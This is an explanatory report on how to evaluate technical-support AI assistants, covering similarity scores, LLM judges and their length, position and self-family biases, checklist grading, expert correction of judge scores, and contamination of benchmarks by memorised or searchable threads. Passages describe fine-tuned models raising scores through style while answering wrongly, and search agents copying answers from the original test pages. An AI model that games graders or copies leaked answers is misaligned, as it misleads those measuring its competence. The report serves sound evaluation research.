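A project can also use text similarity to check its own assistant after an update. It puts the same questions to the old and new versions, compares their answers with each other rather than with the references, and has a maintainer read those that changed most. The comparison program should list any changed commands separately, because replacing "lsqr" with "gmres" would barely lower the similarity score. This check can't show which version is better, but it leaves the maintainer fewer answers to read.

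Long runs of identical words are a good sign of copying. Two people writing independently rarely produce the same 15 words in a row, unless they are quoting an error message or a standard command. If a general model reproduces a run like that from a maintainer's reply, the thread was probably in its training data.

These scores are most likely to mislead when a model has been fine-tuned on old replies, because it learns to predict the words that maintainers use, and using them raises its score. Suppose a general model answers "KSPLSQR solves the least-squares problem". After training on hundreds of replies that begin "use -ksp_type", it answers "use -ksp_type gmres for a rectangular matrix". Its ROUGE-1 score rises from 0 to 0.86, although the first answer was right and the second is wrong. Similarly, the tuned model in Pivarski's HEP-Help trial picked up the style of the old answers but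 invented a function.

Tuning can raise the score by making answers shorter without changing their content. If it cuts the 60-word explanation to ten words that still include all seven from the reference, the score rises from 0.21 to 0.82. To see how much of a gain comes from style, a tester can give the untuned model a few sample replies and a length limit, then compare its score with the tuned model's. The samples should be about other problems, so that they show the model how maintainers write without giving it the solution.

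## Can another language model do the grading?

Another language model can do the grading if it has a good reference answer to grade against and an expert has checked a sample of its grades. Researchers call a model that grades other models' answers an *LLM judge*. It compares meaning, so it can give credit for "KSPLSQR solves the least-squares problem" even when the maintainer wrote "use -ksp_type lsqr". It is also cheap. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) reports costs of $0.25 to $4.16 per thousand comparisons of two answers, while Pivarski needed 5 to 10 minutes to grade a single answer.

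### What the judge receives

A judge needs the question, the answer to be graded, a scale and instructions, and usually the reference answer. For their device-repair test, Rahman and colleagues told the judge to compare each answer with the technician's, ignore grammar and style, and return only a number from 1 to 5. On their scale, a 5 means the answer is fully accurate and covers nearly all the important points, while a 2 means it has major mistakes or missing information. A correct answer that leaves out a lot can therefore get the same grade as a wrong one.

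Under the customer-support prompt in *Adapting Technical-Service LLM Agents with Latent Logic Augmentation, Robust Noise Reduction* (2026), the judge must treat a reply with a technical error as unusable, however good it is otherwise. The judge also receives the earlier conversation, a summary of the ticket and a reference reply. It has to consider whether the new reply moves the problem towards a solution if the customer needs a diagnosis, or whether the steps are complete if the customer asked for instructions.

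Some judges compare two answers instead of grading one. In *RAG4ITOps* (2024), a system for IT operations, the judge compares both answers with a reference divided into seven fields. The solution counts for four points and each other field for one. Separate grades are usually more useful for an archive, because the better of two answers may still be wrong. *Can LLMs Replace Human Evaluators?* (2025) also found, on three software engineering datasets, that judges generally agreed less with human graders when comparing two answers than when scoring one. Even on single answers, agreement ranged from near-human to unusable, depending on the task.

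### StackEval and the value of a reference

In *StackEval*, Shah, Genc and Araci (2024) measured how much a reference answer helps a judge. They collected 925 questions with accepted answers, posted between 2018 and 2023 on Stack Overflow and related sites. Every question and accepted answer had at least one upvote. To test the judges, they picked 136 of the questions and had one of four models answer each. Experts graded these answers from 0 to 3 by comparing them with the accepted ones, and another expert checked the grades. A grade of 2 or 3 counted as acceptable, meaning the user could continue without more help.

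Six models, all now old, then graded the same 136 answers in four ways. The table shows how often they agreed with the experts on whether an answer was acceptable, averaged over ten runs.

| Judge | Question and answer only | Plus step-by-step reasoning | Plus reference | Plus both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78.3% | 73.9% | 83.6% | 84.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.3% | 81.7% | 82.1% | 82.8% |
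| WizardLM-2 | 80.7% | 77.6% | 81.9% | 81.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 78.7% | 76.1% | 80.3% | 81.2% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 79.9% | 80.1% | 81.1% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71.3% | 66.6% | 72.9% | 74.9% |

Shah and colleagues concluded that references consistently make judges more accurate. All six judges did improve with a reference, but five of them gained less than two percentage points, or one or two answers out of 136. GPT-4 Turbo gained about seven answers. The paper's margins of error account for variation between runs but not for the choice of questions. With 136 questions, an accuracy of 84.4 percent has a 95 percent interval of about 77 to 90 percent, so the test is too small to distinguish the best five judges.

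The gain may be small because the models could already answer most of these questions, which cover popular programming languages that make up a large part of any model's training text. A judge trained on little text about a specialized library would probably depend much more on the reference, but StackEval has no such questions. The experts could also see the accepted answer. If it was out of date, the experts and the judge could both have marked down a correct answer, and the test would have counted this as agreement.

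The researchers turned StackEval into public leaderboards. Toqan's *LLM as a Judge* (2024) uses the same 136 samples and lists its last update as September 2024. Toqan's *StackUnseen* (2024) tests models on recent questions, using 194 samples graded by GPT-4 Turbo, and lists its last update as November 2024. The testing continued for longer than these dates suggest. Stack Overflow's *Who watches the watchers?* reports that a given model's score fell by roughly 12 to 14 percent a year over 25 months as newer questions came in.

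StackEval has become too easy. *CodeAssistBench* (2025) reports that current models have an 83 percent success rate on it. Some of the remaining 17 percent must be the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly fails one correct answer in ten, a model that gets everything right will score 90 percent.

### Checks against experts

*QuArch* (Prakash, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail on a judge's errors. It tests knowledge of computer architecture, the design of processors and memory, with questions from university exams and expert contributors. Ten models gave 925 answers to 100 of the open-ended questions, and eleven experts graded the answers by majority vote. The judge was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, and it had the reference solution. Partly correct answers counted as wrong.

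| | Experts: correct | Experts: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 453 | 47 |
| Judge: wrong | 51 | 374 |

The judge agreed with the experts on 827 of the 925 answers, or 89.4 percent, with a kappa of 0.79. The paper's introduction gives 85.5 percent, but the counts support the higher figure. The experts agreed with each other on 90.9 percent of the answers, and a third expert settled the other 84. Prakash and colleagues argue that the judge is therefore about as reliable as a person.

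That comparison favors the judge, because it measures the judge against a consensus but the experts against each other. The two initial graders gave 1,850 grades, and the third expert overruled 84 of them. A single expert therefore differed from the final verdict 4.5 percent of the time, while the judge differed from it 10.6 percent of the time. The experts' figure is somewhat too low, since their own grades helped form the consensus, but the judge was probably still less accurate than a single expert.

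The judge got one grade in ten wrong, but its mistakes nearly canceled out in the overall score. It passed 500 answers, and the experts passed 504.

*ECG-LLM* (Ahrens, Haverkamp and Strodthoff, 2025) fine-tuned models on the literature about electrocardiography, the recording of the heart's electrical activity, and used a language model as a judge to grade answers to 417 questions. A human expert then checked a random sample of the fine-tuned models' answers and agreed with the judge on 80 percent of them. The expert accepted every answer the judge had passed and nearly half of those it had failed, so the judge's mistakes all came from being too strict.

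These figures are consistent only if the judge failed a little over 40 of every 100 answers in the sample. It would score the models just under 60, where the expert would score them nearly 80. The gap may be different for the whole test, because the sample may have contained a larger share of failed answers.

A reference answer makes this kind of error likely. A wrong answer usually contradicts the reference, so the judge catches it. A correct answer can also look like a contradiction if it recommends a different remedy, adds a condition or explains the cause another way. If t is the share of answers that are truly right, s the share of right answers that the judge passes and f the share of wrong answers that it passes, then

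score = s × t + f × (1 − t)

In QuArch, s was 0.90 and f was 0.11, and the two errors cancelled out. In the ECG sample, s was about 0.75 and f was 0, so the models lost about a quarter of the credit they had earned.

This can change the ranking if the judge rejects a larger share of one model's correct answers than another's. Suppose a general model answers 80 percent of the questions correctly, often in its own way, and the judge passes 75 percent of those answers, for a score of 60. A domain-tuned model that has learned to answer as the maintainers do gets only 70 percent right, but the judge passes 90 percent of its correct answers, so it scores 63. Ahrens and colleagues had the expert check only the fine-tuned models, so we can't tell from their check whether the judge was stricter with the others. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the general model in the test, still got the highest score from the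 judge.

When a judge almost never passes a wrong answer, an expert can correct its scores by reading only the answers it failed. A tester can also let the judge give a third verdict, "differs from the reference but may be right", and send the answers that receive it to a maintainer. This also helps when a reference is outdated, because a judge that has to choose between right and wrong will usually follow the reference.

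Judges have had more trouble with code they can't run. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested whether eight models could tell if 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions were correct. GPT-4 Turbo did best but still misjudged many of them. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) tested 26 models as judges on harder programming tasks, and all were much less accurate than on earlier tests. Today's models are stronger, but running the code is still the better check wherever a project can do it.

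### Turning an archived answer into a checklist

A checklist replaces the question "Is this answer like the reference?" with several smaller ones. Each required point gets its own verdict, and the list can name alternatives that the maintainer didn't mention. Jolivet's reply to fujisan, who had used the LU preconditioner on a rectangular matrix, could become this:

| Point | Marks |
|---|---|
| Recommends a solver that accepts rectangular matrices (LSQR or CGLS) | 2 |
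| Explains that the LU preconditioner doesn't accept them | 2 |
| Names a preconditioner that does (PCQR, or another that the manual confirms) | 1 |
| Recommends an option that doesn't exist or needs a square matrix | Minus 2 |

The link to a worked example gets no credit because it is useful but not necessary. The later correction to fujisan's code also gets no credit, unless the question given to the model includes the code.

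The list treats the one-line answers that ROUGE-1 misjudged more sensibly:

| Answer | ROUGE-1 | Checklist |
|---|---|---|
| use -ksp_type gmres for a rectangular matrix | 0.86 | 0 of 5 |
| do not use -ksp_type lsqr for a rectangular matrix | 0.88 | 0 of 5 |
| use -ksp_type cgls for a rectangular matrix | 0.86 | 2 of 5 |
| KSPLSQR solves the least-squares problem | 0 | 2 of 5 |

The two correct answers now get the same marks, and their total is low because they are incomplete. Fujisan would still have had an error after switching to LSQR, because of the LU setting.

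Writing these lists can take a long time. In *RubberDuckBench*, Mohammad, Ayad and colleagues (2026) wrote theirs by hand for 15 questions that developers had raised while reviewing code on GitHub. They studied each project, wrote small programs to prove the right answer, drafted a list and revised it after reading a sample of model answers. Each list took about 12 person-hours, or 180 for all 15. A maintainer who already knows the answer should be much faster.

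One of their lists covers two ways of looking up an entry in a C++ table, "at" and square brackets. An answer starts with seven points. It loses two for saying there is no difference between them, but only one for not saying whether they differ. It loses another point for not mentioning that square brackets won't work in this function, which isn't allowed to change the table. It also loses two for treating missing entries as an important concern, because this program never looks one up. All the lists take off more for false statements than for omissions.

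Mohammad and colleagues tested 20 models, most of them from 2025. The best, Grok 4, scored 69 percent, but no model answered more than two of the 15 questions completely correctly in all three attempts. Most of the points were partial credit. A project that uses checklists should therefore also report how many answers had every essential point, since a user who gets two thirds of a fix may still be stuck.

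Even with these detailed lists, the researchers graded by hand. Three of them, using the lists, reached an agreement of 0.991 on a scale where 1 is perfect. With LLM judges, agreement was 0.709, and some scores were off by more than 20 percent.

A judge may do better with a narrower task than awarding points. *TechSupportEval*, a method the research group NetManAIOps published in 2025, gives the judge model two such tasks instead of asking it for a grade. In the first, the judge uses the answer under test to fill in key terms that have been removed from the reference. For Sam, whose script died on the login node, the text might be "Submit the script as a job on a ___ node and request ___ GB of memory." If the answer contains "compute" and "64", the judge can fill both blanks, and a program checks them. In the second, the judge uses the answer to put the reference's shuffled steps back in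 order, which tests whether the answer contains all the steps in the right sequence.

NetManAIOps tested grading by a language model on 282 questions from TechQA, the IBM dataset of Chakravarti and colleagues. Three systems with retrieval answered the questions, and five experts marked the answers right or wrong. The grading method reached an AUC of 0.91, meaning a randomly chosen right answer got a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 91 percent of the time. NetManAIOps reports that this is 7.6 percent better than the best earlier method.

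TechQA's official documents suit this method because they have clear terms and steps, which many archived replies lack. The blanks require the details in the reference, so an answer that tells Sam to request 48 GB would fail even if 48 GB were enough. A strong model may also fill a blank from its own knowledge instead of the answer. A tester can check for this by giving the model the blanks with an empty answer and removing any blanks it fills correctly.

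Writing the lists can be partly automated. *FreshStack*, a method for testing search systems, generates short required points, called nuggets, from community questions and answers. A model could draft the list from a thread and a maintainer could correct it, which is quicker than writing it from scratch. The maintainer would have to add the valid alternatives, since they often aren't in the thread.

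### Grading without an expert's answer

Sometimes there is no archived answer to use, because the right answer depends on the state of a system when the question is asked. CMS, one of the large experiments at the particle physics laboratory CERN, has run an assistant for its computing operators since February 2026. Operators ask it why a data transfer failed, for example. Of the 270 questions that the team took from real use, 71 needed live information.

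In *Archi*, Lugato, Lavezzo and colleagues (2026) had CMS experts and four LLM judges grade the assistant on a scale from 1 to 5. The experts rated answers to 63 of the questions for correctness and usefulness, without knowing which system had written them. The LLM judges saw only the question and the answer, and rated the same systems for relevance, completeness, specificity and helpfulness.

| System | Experts | Four judges |
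|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, searches repeatedly, live data | 4.16 | 4.59 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, searches repeatedly, live data | 3.80 | 4.13 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, searches repeatedly, live data | 3.79 | 4.32 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, searches repeatedly, no live data | 3.74 | 4.10 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, searches once | 2.45 | 3.44 |

The judges ranked the systems almost as the experts did, swapping only two that the experts had rated about equal. This is good evidence that judges can tell, without reference answers, which of two quite different systems is better.

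The judges' scores themselves are less trustworthy. The experts gave the weakest system 2.45, while the judges gave it 3.44, including 4.09 for relevance. Someone who saw only the judges' scores would think it was a passable assistant. The numbers aren't exactly comparable, because the two scales measure different things and the experts rated that system on only 53 of the questions. But the judges' four criteria don't include correctness, and without a reference they would have had little basis for assessing it.

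Lugato and colleagues tried to compensate by instructing the judges in the prompt to treat invented ticket numbers or data as worse than honest vagueness, and to lower the score for specific details without evidence. A judge can detect that a detail has no source, but it can't open a cited ticket to check whether it exists or supports the claim.

In real use, an operator asked the assistant for a command to list the file paths of a dataset. The assistant gave one from the official documentation, but it failed because it used an argument that existed only in a newer release than the one CMS had installed. A judge without a reference would probably have given this answer high marks, because it was relevant, specific and based on a real source. Comparing it with a maintainer's reply that showed the working command would have exposed the error.

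ATLAS, another large CERN experiment, has an assistant called chATLAS that searches its internal documents. In *chATLAS*, Egan, Elliot and colleagues (2026) use reference answers, but a language model wrote most of them. The model received a passage from the documentation, made up a question that the passage answers, and wrote the reference from it. Only the questions from the experiment's support forum come from users and have answers from people. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, receives the question, the reference and the answer, and returns yes or no.

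These references are easy to produce in large numbers, but they repeat errors in the documents. Egan and colleagues write that much of the ATLAS wiki is outdated. If a page describes an old procedure, the reference describes it too, and an assistant that finds the same page gets full marks for wrong advice. The team reduced this problem by including only wiki pages edited in the previous five years. Still, the score mainly measures whether the assistant reports the documents correctly, while an expert's answer can show that the documents are wrong.

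User votes can't replace grades, because users vote rarely and inconsistently. Two chATLAS users asked almost the same question about how the detector's coordinates are defined and got comparably good answers, but one voted the answer up and the other voted it down. Votes can still point a maintainer to answers worth reading. One user rightly voted down an answer that said there had been only two "ATLAS Weeks", when there have been hundreds; the assistant had found two wiki pages from 2001 and 2002.

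### Length, position and family

Stack Overflow's article lists the usual biases of LLM judges. They give higher scores to wordier answers, tend to pick the answer that comes first, and may favor answers that resemble what they would have written.

The prompts in *Archi* and *RAG4ITOps* both tell the judge not to reward length, but that instruction may not remove the bias. A tester can measure the bias by adding a paragraph of true but useless advice to each of 30 graded answers and having the judge grade them again. If the scores rise, the judge is rewarding length. Grading against a list of required points makes this less likely, because padding doesn't add any of those points.

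Position matters only when the judge compares two answers, and swapping them corrects for it. In Lushtaku and colleagues' software, the judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, and the program turns the difference into a probability that A is better:

P(A better) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.3 × (score of A − score of B)))

Suppose the judge gives 8 to whichever answer comes first and 6 to the other. The formula gives A 0.65 when A comes first and 0.35 when B comes first. The average is 0.5, so the two answers are tied, as they should be. A tester who ran only the first order would have recorded a preference for A on every question.

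Comparisons have another problem, which swapping can't solve. Lushtaku and colleagues compared the verdicts of recent judges, including Gemini 3.1 Flash and GPT-5.4 nano, with people's preferences between strong models, and found a kappa of only 0.08 to 0.17. When the researchers judged 200 such pairs, they reached 0.2, so the task is largely a matter of taste. The judge in QuArch, which had to decide whether an answer matched a known solution, reached 0.79. The two tests used different questions and models, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a project should ask its judge about correctness instead of preference.

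A judge's preference for its own family is harder to detect, because the best model may really come from the same company as the judge. In the chATLAS test, OpenAI's open gpt-oss models scored highest for correctness with an OpenAI judge, but other OpenAI models scored lower, so family preference can't be the whole explanation. According to Stack Overflow, reference answers reduce this bias a little, and the bias is weaker for coding questions, which mostly have objective answers. Lushtaku and colleagues note that both open and closed judges have the bias, but that it is harder to investigate in closed ones.

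The best protection is to use judges from at least two companies and check whether they rank the models in the same order. Two judges disagreed in the Purdue help-desk test. If the rankings differ, the project needs experts to settle the order.

### Checking a judge on a hand-graded sample

Before relying on a judge, a project can test it on its own archive in a few days:

1. Run the judge on all the answers. For each system in the comparison, draw 50 answers that it passed and 50 that it failed, at random.
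2. Have an expert grade these answers blind, without seeing the judge's verdict either, and let the expert overrule the reference. A second expert should grade some of them to measure agreement.
3. Count the judge's two kinds of error separately for each system: wrong answers that it passed and right answers that it failed.
4. If the errors have a pattern, such as failing valid alternatives, change the prompt or the references. Then test the new version on answers that played no part in the change.
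5. Correct each system's score with the expert's results, and publish both figures.

The correction is simple. If P is the share of answers that the judge passed, a the share of the passed answers that the expert found right, and b the share of the failed answers that the expert found right, then

corrected score = P × a + (1 − P) × b

Suppose the judge passed 60 percent of a system's answers. The expert checks 50 of the passed answers and 50 of the failed ones, and finds that 48 of the passed answers (a = 0.96) and 20 of the failed ones (b = 0.40) are right. The corrected score is 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.74, or 74 percent. With samples of this size, its 95 percent interval is about 67 to 80 percent. The judge's score of 60 percent was clearly too low, but this check couldn't separate two systems whose corrected scores differ by only three points.

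Drawing equal numbers of passed and failed answers matters because a random sample from a system that the judge usually passes would contain few failures, and in *ECG-LLM* all the errors were among the failed answers. Checking each system separately also matters, because a judge that is stricter with one of them can reverse the ranking. Checking two systems would require 200 answers, or 17 to 33 hours at Pivarski's pace. Ten systems would take weeks, so a project might check only the leading ones.

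The results hold only for the judge that the expert checked. Companies can update closed models without notice or withdraw them, and OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o, which several well-known benchmarks used as their judge. A project should record the exact version of the judge, the prompt and the settings, and keep every answer and grade. When it has to switch judges, it can run the new one on the same hand-graded answers and compare the errors without asking the expert to grade them again.

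## Does a high score show knowledge or a memorised thread?

A model tested on fujisan's question to PETSc's mailing list about a rectangular matrix may have learned from Jolivet's reply, or may be able to look it up. If the model recommends KSPLSQR, the tester can't tell whether it would also help a user whose problem nobody has answered yet.

The reply can reach the model in three ways. It may have been in the training data (contamination). The project may have put the thread in the index that the system searches for documents. Or the model may work as an *agent*, which can search the web over several steps, and open the original page during the test. A public archive can do little about the training data. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reproduces an October 2026 statement in which Stack Overflow says its content helps to train models and strengthen retrieval systems.

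A model doesn't memorise everything in its training data, though. GPT-5.2 had probably trained on at least part of Dataverse's issue tracker, which has been public for more than ten years. But in a test by Guan and colleagues, it did poorly at finding the causes of old Dataverse bugs without retrieval. Popular threads are more likely to be memorised, because other sites quote and copy them, which repeats the same answer many times in the training data.

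### What StackRepoQA found

Alebachew and colleagues looked for signs of memorised answers in StackRepoQA, their set of 1,318 Stack Overflow questions about Java projects. They tested two models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, on 482 of the questions, which covered 49 projects. Each model answered first directly and then as a group of agents that could search the project's code by similarity to the question and through a database of the code's structure, such as which method calls which.

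Both models graded the answers from 1 to 10 against the accepted ones. On a sample of 30 answers, the models' grades agreed with two engineers' grades about as well as the engineers agreed with each other. The table shows the average grades for questions that were actually about the project. A model's *training cutoff* is the date of the latest text in its training data, here April 2024 for Claude and June 2024 for GPT-4o.

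| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, all questions | 6.54 | 6.93 |
| Direct answers, questions from before the cutoff | 6.59 | 6.97 |
| Direct answers, questions from after the cutoff | 5.44 | 5.97 |
| Agents with access to the project's code | 6.95 | 5.20 |

Retrieval improved only Claude's performance, although Alebachew and colleagues conclude that retrieval improves performance. GPT-4o did much worse as a group of agents than on its own.

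Both models lost a point or more on questions from after their cutoff. The researchers take this as evidence that the models owed much of their success on older questions to memory. They don't report how many questions came after the cutoff, but the averages imply a number. If x is the share of later questions, then for Claude

6.59 × (1 − x) + 5.44 × x = 6.54

which gives an x of about 0.04, and GPT-4o's figures give the same. The drop therefore rests on perhaps 15 to 20 questions. By the paper's own tests, chance alone would rarely produce it (p = 0.0009 for Claude and 0.0024 for GPT-4o), but so few questions can easily differ from the other 400 in topic or difficulty.

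The researchers also found answers that were nearly word-for-word copies of the accepted ones, and give five examples but no total. Some are weaker evidence of memorisation than others. In one, the model told the user to replace a primitive int with the wrapper type Integer, which is what most Java programmers would say. In another, it used the phrase "Stateful Behaviour" for WireMock, a testing tool, which could just as well have come from the tool's documentation. The near-copy of an explanation about covering a method in JUnit 4 is harder to account for unless the model had seen the thread, since people word explanations in many different ways.

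The third piece of evidence comes from telling the models to ignore what they already knew and use only what the agents retrieved. Claude then scored 6.11, less than with no access to the code. But the instruction also rules out ordinary knowledge of Java, which a good answer needs, so the lower score doesn't show that Claude had been relying on memorised threads. It is also unclear whether Claude followed the instruction. It still scored 5.60 on the control questions, which were unrelated to the project whose code the agents were searching. Files from the wrong project can't have supplied those answers, so either Claude used its own knowledge anyway or the judges graded answers with little content generously.

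### Memory or harder questions?

The usual test for memorisation is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff, as StackRepoQA does. If the model had seen only the older threads, its score should drop on the newer ones. But the questions have changed too. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (2026) classified 54,600 Stack Overflow questions by difficulty, 30 for each day over five years. Basic questions fell from an average of 33.5 percent before generative AI came out to 6.7 percent three years later. Advanced ones rose from 15 to 53.8 percent, presumably because people now take their easy questions to a chatbot.

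Suppose a model has never seen any of the threads, and answers 90 percent of basic questions correctly, 70 percent of intermediate ones and 40 percent of advanced ones. These three rates are invented, while the shares come from the study:

| Difficulty | Share before | Share three years later | Model's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 33.5% | 6.7% | 90% |
| Intermediate | 51.5% | 39.5% | 70% |
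| Advanced | 15.0% | 53.8% | 40% |
| **Overall score** | **72%** | **55%** | |

The score falls by 17 points although the model had nothing to remember. A tester who ignored difficulty would report serious contamination.

Topics shift as well. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (2026) counted 6,503 tags, the topic labels on Stack Overflow questions, that first appeared after ChatGPT's release. The fastest-growing older tags include particular software versions, such as spring-boot-3 and php-8.2. *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) gives the example of a question from May 2025 about resuming a program in LangGraph, a tool for building agents. A model with an earlier cutoff may fail on this question because it knows too little about LangGraph. That is a weakness, but it doesn't mean that the model memorised the older threads.

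The results in StackRepoQA hint that difficulty played a part. Access to the project's code raised Claude's score by 0.41 on older questions but by only 0.24 on later ones. If Claude had only lacked information about recent versions, we might expect the code to have helped more on the later questions.

A second model with a later cutoff can separate the two explanations better. Let E be a model whose cutoff falls between the older and the newer questions, and L a model whose cutoff comes after all of them. Harder questions lower both models' scores, but only E has missed the newer threads, so

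effect of the cutoff = (E's older score − E's newer score) − (L's older score − L's newer score)

If E falls from 72 to 50 and L from 78 to 61, the effect is 22 − 17 = 5 points. Without L, the tester would have attributed all 22 points to the cutoff. The method assumes that harder questions lower both models' scores equally, and the 5 points still include the effect of L's better knowledge of new software as well as that of any memorised threads. StackRepoQA's two models can't serve as E and L because their cutoffs are only six weeks apart. Running a 2026 model on the same 482 questions would cost little.

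Kabir and colleagues found that the 2023 ChatGPT made more errors on questions from after its release, but this result has the same ambiguity. ChatGPT's answers to older questions were also more often wordy (83 percent were not concise, against 71 percent for newer ones), so a judge that rewards length would exaggerate the gap.

### Newer models

*DSEffi-Bench* (2026) repeated the comparison with recent models on 1,000 data science tasks drawn from Stack Overflow, 904 from before June 2024 and 96 from after. GPT-5.4 passed 67.6 percent of the older tasks and 60.4 percent of the newer ones. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same on both (61.4 and 60.4 percent), and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on the newer tasks. Across all 16 models, pass rates fell by an average of 3.5 percent.

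With only 96 newer tasks, a score of 60 percent has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so even GPT-5.4's drop could be due to chance. The June 2024 dividing date is a more serious problem, because models released in 2026 were probably trained on text from well after it and may have seen both groups of threads. The small drop therefore can't show that newer models memorise less. A before-and-after test has to use each model's own training cutoff, and a project has to find new questions each time it tests a newer model.

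Copied text is a more direct sign of memorisation, and it doesn't depend on a date. In *E2E-SWE* (2026), agents built 186 programs from specifications, all of which already existed in public repositories. The researchers measured what share of the overlapping 12-token runs in the agents' code also occurred in the original, where tokens are words, names and symbols. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 showed the strongest signs of memorisation, so the problem persists in stronger models.

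The same count works on support answers. An answer of 40 tokens contains 29 overlapping runs of 12. If 20 tokens in a row match the maintainer's reply, nine of the 29 runs match, or 31 percent. To find out how many matches come only from commands and error messages, the tester can run the count on threads from after the model's cutoff, which the model can't have memorised. Only a clearly higher rate on the older threads is a sign of memory. A low rate doesn't rule out memory, because a model can remember what a reply recommended and put it in its own words.

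### FreshStack's answer is to keep rebuilding the test

*FreshStack*, a 2025 paper by researchers at the University of Waterloo and the company Databricks, treats contamination and outdated answers as parts of one problem. Both arise because a test stays the same while models and software change. The paper also describes a third effect, that developers who repeatedly test on the same questions end up fitting their systems to them. It proposes a mostly automatic process that can build a new test whenever the old one has aged.

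The researchers chose five topics from those that appeared on Stack Overflow from 2023 on and had at least 50 posts: LangChain (a library for programs that use language models), versions 7 and 8 of the image-recognition software Yolo, recent versions of the web frameworks Laravel and Angular, and the game engine Godot 4. They took questions with accepted answers from January 2023 to June 2024 and used GPT-4o to break each answer into about three nuggets, or required points. They also copied code and documentation from four to ten GitHub repositories per topic. They then used several search programs to look for passages that supported each nugget, and GPT-4o to judge whether the passages did.

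The process then dropped every question with a nugget that no document supported, which cut the set from 1,149 questions to 672. The filter should catch many answers that are outdated because of changes to the software, since current documents won't support them. It also removes questions that maintainers could answer only from their own experience, the ones an archive is most useful for. The filter depends on GPT-4o's judgment, too. When an expert checked 60 of its matches between nuggets and documents, 72 percent were right, 12 percent were partly right and 17 percent were wrong.

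The team estimates that building all five sets cost $260 to $275, and that having people do the same work would cost $19,000 to $20,000. At the lower price, a project could rebuild its test for every new generation of models.

In the main test, OpenAI models answered the questions with and without retrieved documents. The table gives the average share of nuggets that an answer fully covered, over the five topics:

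| | GPT-4o (cutoff October 2023) | GPT-4.1 (cutoff June 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| No documents | 56% | 60% |
| Documents found with the question | 60% | 63% |
| Documents found with the reference's nuggets | 64% | 68% |

The last row is an upper limit, since a real system doesn't have the reference to search with. Even with the reference, the models left out about a third of the nuggets, so poor search was only part of the difficulty.

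GPT-4.1 without documents did as well as GPT-4o with them. The researchers suspect this is because GPT-4.1's training data ran to June 2024 and covered the whole period of the questions. That is plausible, but GPT-4.1 may simply be a better model. GPT-4o's training data also covered the first ten of the 18 months, so neither model was tested only on questions posted after its training data ended. Scores by month of posting would help to show which explanation is right, but the paper doesn't give them. The researchers accept that they can't rule out contamination, because Stack Overflow and GitHub are both public. Any model with a training cutoff after June 2024 may have seen all 672 questions, so the original sets now have the problem that the process was meant to prevent.

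### Private, reworded and invented questions

A private archive like Purdue's avoids most of the problem, but a project that sends its questions to a commercial model gives up some of the secrecy unless the company promises not to train on them. A project with both public and private archives, such as PETSc, could compare a model's scores on the two. If the model did much better on public installation questions than on private ones of similar difficulty, memorisation would be a likely reason. The project would have to mask the private messages first, and ask whether their senders would mind.

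Rewording public questions is an easier way to check for memorisation. *RepoReasoner* (2026) tried this on tests in which a model predicts the output of a piece of code. The researchers used a program to change the inputs and outputs in a way meant to keep the logic identical. GPT-4.1 mini's success rate fell from 67 to 59 percent, and that of Qwen 2.5, a small open model, fell from 51 to 42 percent. The researchers conclude that all the models relied partly on memory. In one of their examples, however, the new version contained invalid attributes that the model failed to notice. Spotting an error may be harder than processing valid data, so part of the drop may come from added difficulty, as with questions from after a cutoff.

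A light rewording of fujisan's question would change the 33 by 17 matrix to 40 by 12 and paraphrase the message. This makes it harder to recite Jolivet's reply, but a model that remembers the gist will still recognise the problem. A better version changes the problem so that the old answer no longer fits. If the matrix has 33 rows and 33 columns, the LU preconditioner accepts it, and a model that still warns against LU because the matrix is rectangular is probably reciting the thread. A maintainer has to confirm each new answer, so this works for dozens of questions rather than thousands.

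A question about something that doesn't exist, like the made-up solver KSPBurb, has no archived answer for a model to memorise. Someone first has to check that no add-on uses the name. These questions test only whether a model will say that it can't find something. A model could pass by denying that anything unfamiliar exists, so the tester should mix in real functions that few people use. Once a paper explains that KSPBurb is invented, later models can learn that from the paper, so the next test needs a new name.

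### The thread in the index or on the web

Removing the test thread from a search index may leave its text elsewhere. On a mailing list, later messages usually quote earlier ones, so deleting Jolivet's message would leave much of it in fujisan's reply. Near-duplicate questions are a separate problem, as the Purdue filter showed.

Guan and colleagues report that the Dataverse index held 1,457 records from about 1,396 issues, so a leak through second records of the same bug can have affected at most about 60 issues, or 5 percent of those tested. That is far too few to explain the close matches that the system found for more than half of the issues. Nearly all of these matches must be records of very similar bugs, unless the removal of each tested issue's own record failed somewhere. The paper doesn't list which records the system retrieved, so a reader can't tell whether it did. A tester who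 logged the identifiers of the retrieved records could check in minutes by searching the log for each test issue's own number.

Web search is harder to control. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leak. In the mildest, the search results contain URLs that reveal the test's name or the question's number. In the second, the agent finds a page with enough context about the question to narrow its search. In the worst, a page contains both the question and the correct answer, which the agent only has to copy. With archived threads, the worst level is normal, because the original page shows the question directly above the reply, and an agent that searches for the user's error message may well find that page at the top of the results.

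Blocking the archive's address does not stop an assistant from finding the answer in mirrors, copied pages or downloads of the whole archive. It also blocks every other thread on the site, which an assistant in real use could read, so the score may understate how well the assistant would do for users. Blocking only the page with the answer keeps the other threads available but does not block the copies.

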